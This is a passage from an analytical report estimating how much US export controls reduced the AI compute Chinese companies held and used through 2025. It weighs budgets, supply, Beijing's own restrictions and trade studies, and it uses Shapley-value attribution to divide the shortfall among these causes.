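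Subtracting all the smuggled chips seems right. Epoch AI notes that gray-market demand appeared to fall when the US said in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again, which suggests that buyers were buying smuggled chips in place of legal ones. Subtracting all the remote compute is harder to defend, because it assumes that without the controls, Chinese companies would have used no data centers abroad. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China and would have wanted some computing power near them. If Chinese companies would have used half of the remote compute anyway, the shortfall in used compute is 0.6 to 1.5 million.

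### How other assumptions change the answer

| Assumption | Shortfall in held compute (H100e) | Shortfall in used compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.1 to 2.0 million | 0.1 to 0.9 million |
| China's share would have been 13% | 0.3 to 0.6 million | None |
| China's share would have been 10% | 0 to 0.2 million | None |
| Budgets would have limited purchases to 1.7 to 2.3 million | 0.6 to 1.4 million | 0 to 0.4 million |
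| Companies would have bought 0.5 million fewer Chinese-made chips | 0.6 to 1.5 million | 0 to 0.4 million |

China's share matters most. The sales evidence fits 13% to 20% better than 26%, and at 13% most of the shortfall disappears.

The budget figures are a soft ceiling, because they cover only four buyers but also had to pay for Chinese-made chips.

The original calculation assumes that Huawei and its Chinese rivals would have sold just as many chips if Nvidia had stayed in the market. IFP defends a similar assumption, arguing that American chips would add to China's total rather than replace domestic ones, because Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand and Beijing will make sure that somebody buys what they produce. This argument is persuasive for H200 sales in 2026, after the controls had already reshaped the market, but less so for a world in which Nvidia had never lost its 90% share.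 The last row therefore removes half a million H100e of Chinese-made chips.

"None" in the table stands for a negative number, which would mean that the controls gave Chinese companies more compute than they would otherwise have had. That is hard to believe, because the controls made compute more expensive. More likely, the assumed share is too low, or the companies would have rented a good deal of compute abroad anyway.

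### What the same money would have bought

Prices provide a check that doesn't depend on China's share of world output. Suppose Chinese companies had spent the same amount, but at the prices buyers elsewhere paid.

- The $18 billion that went to H20s would have bought 380,000 to 500,000 more H100e.
- The money that went to the half million H100e of displaced Chinese chips would have bought perhaps 1.2 to 1.9 times as much from Nvidia, or 100,000 to 450,000 more H100e. The low end reflects IFP's estimate that an H200 gives about 16% more processing per dollar than Huawei's 910C, and the high end reflects the worse value of the older 910B.
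- The A800s and H800s cost about as much per H100e as unrestricted chips, so they add nothing.

The total is roughly half a million to a million H100e. It applies to the compute companies used, whether rented or owned, because renting costs about as much per H100e as buying. Tencent's contract in Japan works out at $32,000 per H100e. A company that bought chips instead of renting them would therefore have used a similar amount of compute, but the compute it held would have risen by the amount it stopped renting.

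This estimate leaves out the markup on smuggled chips. Buyers paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and at normal prices the same money would have bought another 300,000 to 700,000 H100e. But a company that needed 2,000 chips for one cluster might have kept the savings instead of buying more chips.

The most defensible estimates are therefore that the controls reduced the compute Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025 by 0.5 to 1 million H100e, and the compute they held by 0.6 to 1.5 million H100e. Without the controls, they could have used about 15% to 35% more compute and would have held about 30% to 75% more.

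### Which limit decides what companies buy

Several limits applied to Chinese purchases at once, and in any one year most of them made no difference. A simple model treats the lowest limit as the one that counts:

*purchases = the smallest of: what buyers want, what they can afford, what suppliers can deliver, what the US allows and what Beijing allows*

The numbers below are invented, in thousands of H100e, but the order of the limits resembles that of the real years.

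| Limit | A year like 2024 | A year like 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers want | 900 | 2,000 |
| Buyers can afford | 500 | 1,500 |
| Suppliers can deliver | 700 | 1,200 |
| The US allows | 200 | 900 |
| Beijing allows | No limit | 200 |
| **Purchases** | **200** | **200** |

Companies buy 200 in both years, but for different reasons. In the year like 2024, American rules limit purchases. If the US lifts them, purchases rise by 300 to 500, which is all the companies have the money to buy. Giving the companies more money while the rules stay in place doesn't increase purchases.

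In the year that resembles 2026, Beijing's limit holds purchases to 200, and they would stay there if only the US lifted its rules. If only Beijing lifted its limit, purchases would rise to 900, the American cap.

The model fits 2026 better than 2024, because the US capped the number of H200s but never the number of H20s. It limited the H20's speed, which raised the price of compute to about $80,000 per H100e, and a company with more money could still buy more. Budgets and US rules therefore both limited how much compute a company could get. With $8 billion, a company could buy 100,000 H100e in the form of H20s, or about 270,000 at an open-market price of $30,000. With $16 billion, it could buy 200,000 or about 530,000. The richer company lost twice as much compute to the controls, so any increase in Chinese budgets also increased the controls' effect.

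### Why the order matters

When two limits block the same purchases, the share of the increase credited to removing each one depends on which is removed first. In the year that resembles 2026, removing both the American and the Chinese limits raises purchases from 200 to 1,200, the most that supply allows.

| Order | Gain credited to lifting US rules | Gain credited to lifting Beijing's rules |
|---|---|---|
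| The US goes first | 0 | 1,000 |
| Beijing goes first | 300 | 700 |
| Average | 150 | 850 |

If the US rules are removed first, they appear to have blocked no chips, because Beijing's limit still holds. If Beijing's limit is removed first, the US cap blocks 300. Both rows are correct, so there is no natural way to divide the 1,000 missing chips between the two governments.

The average in the last row is called the Shapley value, after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains when several people cooperate. Each cause's share is the average amount it adds when it is removed, taken over every possible order of removal. The shares always add up to the whole shortfall, and a cause that never makes a difference gets a share of zero.

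In the year like 2024, lifting the American rules, the budget limits and the supply limits together raises purchases from 200 to 900. The three can be lifted in six orders. Lifting them in the order just listed adds 300, 200 and 200. If the American rules are lifted last, they account for all 700, because lifting the other limits has no effect while the rules are in place. Averaging all six orders attributes about 467 to the American rules, 167 to the budget limits and 67 to the supply limits.

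The compute shortfall is what Chinese companies would gain if only the controls disappeared, which in this example is 300 of the 467. The other 167 are chips they could have had only with more money or more supply as well. Averaging is a fair way to divide responsibility between two governments, but it overstates what either could change by acting alone in a year like 2024.

### If American rules caused Beijing's

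Averaging also assumes that either limit could be removed while the other stayed in place. If Beijing restricts American chips because US controls made their supply unreliable, then without those controls there would be no Chinese restrictions either. The whole gain of 1,000 would be due to the US controls, and the table row that credits them with zero would not apply, because it assumes that the Chinese restrictions would exist without them.

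A mixed case is more likely. Suppose that without the controls Beijing would still have protected Huawei, but with a looser limit of 800. The controls would then account for 600 of the missing 1,000, and Beijing's own aims for 400. Choosing that limit requires a judgment about Chinese politics. The evidence suggests that the controls caused most of the restrictions on private companies through 2025, but it is less clear about 2026.

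The effect of a change in US policy also depends on its date. Raising the H200 cap in late 2026 would not have changed Beijing's policy, because Chinese officials would still have remembered four years of changing American rules. If the US had never imposed the controls, Beijing might never have adopted that policy. The controls could therefore be responsible for most of the shortfall even if loosening them now would add very little to China's compute.

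### Studies that use comparison groups

The estimates so far all use Chinese companies' past purchases, budgets or orders to infer what they would have bought. Economists have instead compared trade that the controls affected with similar trade that they did not affect. If the two would otherwise have moved together, the difference between them is the effect of the controls.

*The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) uses monthly trade records from January 2018 to September 2023, covering 672 kinds of machinery and electronics exported by 36 countries. It compares shipments of controlled products to China with shipments of the same products to other countries and of other products to China. After October 2022, the number of processors the US exported to China fell by 56% relative to those other shipments.

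This is little evidence of how the controls affected AI chips, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and many of them never pass through an American port on their way to China. Hayakawa also looked at Taiwan's exports of graphics processors, the broad category that includes Nvidia's accelerators. The number exported rose by about 40% after the US told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed a license for the A100 and H100. He attributes the increase to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could still sell.

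The 40% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 5% to 87%. The trade category is also too broad, since it covers computer parts and accessories in general. The method removes any change in China's imports that was common to all supplying countries, so it shows that Taiwan gained relative to other suppliers but not whether China's total imports rose. Still, the result fits the other evidence that the 2022 rule left Chinese companies free to buy plenty of arithmetic performance. The data end just before the October 2023 rule, which did the most to restrict those purchases.

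*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) extended the period to August 2024. It covered 32 product categories from seven major exporters, counting the European Union as one. It made three comparisons at once: before and after each new rule, China against other destinations, and controlled against uncontrolled products. American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36%, depending on the statistical method. Taiwan's fell by 26%, but there was no average change across all the exporters outside the US.

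The decline in Taiwan is the more relevant result for AI chips, and the timing suggests the controls may have contributed. Across the exporters outside the US, chip shipments to China rose slightly in the first months after new rules and fell significantly after about seven. But Bonnet and colleagues could not isolate accelerators. These are a small part of the thousands of kinds of chips in the trade categories studied, and they often ship inside servers, which have their own trade codes. The study also could not separate the effect of the controls from a general fall in Chinese demand for the controlled types of chips. If Chinese buyers were switching to domestic suppliers for other reasons, the method would count that as an effect of the controls.

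Studies that use finer product categories do not necessarily find larger effects. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched controlled goods to ten-digit American trade codes, which are much more specific than the six-digit codes in the other two studies, and did not find the effect they expected from export controls. But their data end in 2021, so they cover the rules against companies such as Huawei but not the limits on AI chips.

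A 2007 US rule offers better evidence on whether controls lead companies to replace foreign products with domestic ones. The rule restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. The US had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only products in the dropped categories. The comparison is more convincing than most because the US had considered restricting both groups of products.

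The affected companies' imports of restricted products from the US fell by about 90%, and their total imports of those products fell by 55%, so other suppliers did not make up the difference. The companies' research spending rose by 49%. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the restricted products more than quadrupled.

These results support the idea that the controls caused some of Huawei's sales. They also suggest that companies look for substitutes without orders from Beijing, since Liu and colleagues found the increase in innovation mainly among companies that the state did not own. But this evidence is about patents, and a Chinese company could file one in 2009 without access to the world's most advanced factories, whereas Huawei needed TSMC's dies and Korean memory to make accelerators.

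None of these studies measures compute, so they can't narrow the estimate of half a million to a million H100e. They help with the timing because, like the sales records, they indicate that the October 2022 rule did not cut China off from AI chips.

### Dividing the gap through 2025

Keeping the 26% share from before the controls would have meant buying about 1.8 million H100e more than the 1.06 million that Chinese companies actually got from foreign chipmakers and smugglers after October 2022. That gap can be divided roughly among the causes:

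| Cause | Part of the gap (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies would not have kept up with the American boom in spending | 0.7 to 1.4 million |
| US controls | 0.3 to 1.1 million |
| Limited chip supply | Up to 0.1 million |
| Beijing's restrictions | About 0.1 million or less |

The first row is the difference between a 26% share and the better-supported range of 13% to 20%. The supply and Beijing estimates overlap with the figure for the controls, so adding the rows would count some of the shortfall twice. The supply estimate assumes that Nvidia could not have raised its output at all in 2025, and the Beijing estimate covers the H20s that Nvidia could not sell in the second half of that year.

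The price comparison suggests the true figure for the controls is in the upper part of its range, but money probably explains at least as much of this gap as the controls do.

### The verdict by period

The next table breaks down the shortfall in held compute by year, using Epoch AI's figures for smuggling. It leaves out AMD's small sales and does not adjust for Chinese-made chips.

| Year | Foreign chips received (H100e) | Shortfall at a 13% share | Shortfall at 20% | Shortfall at 26% |
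|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to 2023 | 0.15 million | None | 0.03 million | 0.08 million |
| 2024 | 0.31 million | 0.04 million | 0.22 million | 0.38 million |
| 2025 | 0.55 million | 0.39 million | 0.90 million | 1.34 million |

At every share, about three quarters or more of the shortfall comes from 2025.

**October 2022 to October 2023.** While the H800 was on sale, the controls had little effect on how much compute Chinese developers acquired. Cautious budgets and the worldwide shortage of Nvidia chips limited their purchases more than the controls did.

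**October 2023 to April 2025.** US export controls became the main cause of the shortfall, since neither Chinese policy nor Nvidia's manufacturing capacity prevented Chinese companies from buying better chips. In the year to January 2025, Chinese companies got about 270,000 H100e less from the H20s they bought than they would have got by spending the same money on H100s. The controls reduced how much compute they got for their spending, though the amount they spent depended on how much money they had.

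Since April 2025, the cause of the shortfall has differed by chip. The US and then China blocked the H20, but that chip is too slow for either decision to have changed the shortfall much. Most of the 2025 shortfall consists of Blackwell chips, which the US did not allow China to buy at any point that year. Beijing never had the chance to refuse them, but unless it would have done so, US controls are the main cause of the 2025 shortfall.

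In 2026 Beijing's policy became the limit on how many H200s entered China. Letting in the chips stored in Hong Kong would raise the compute held inside China by about a quarter. American rules still kept out Nvidia's newer data center chips, so no one can observe whether Beijing would have let those in.
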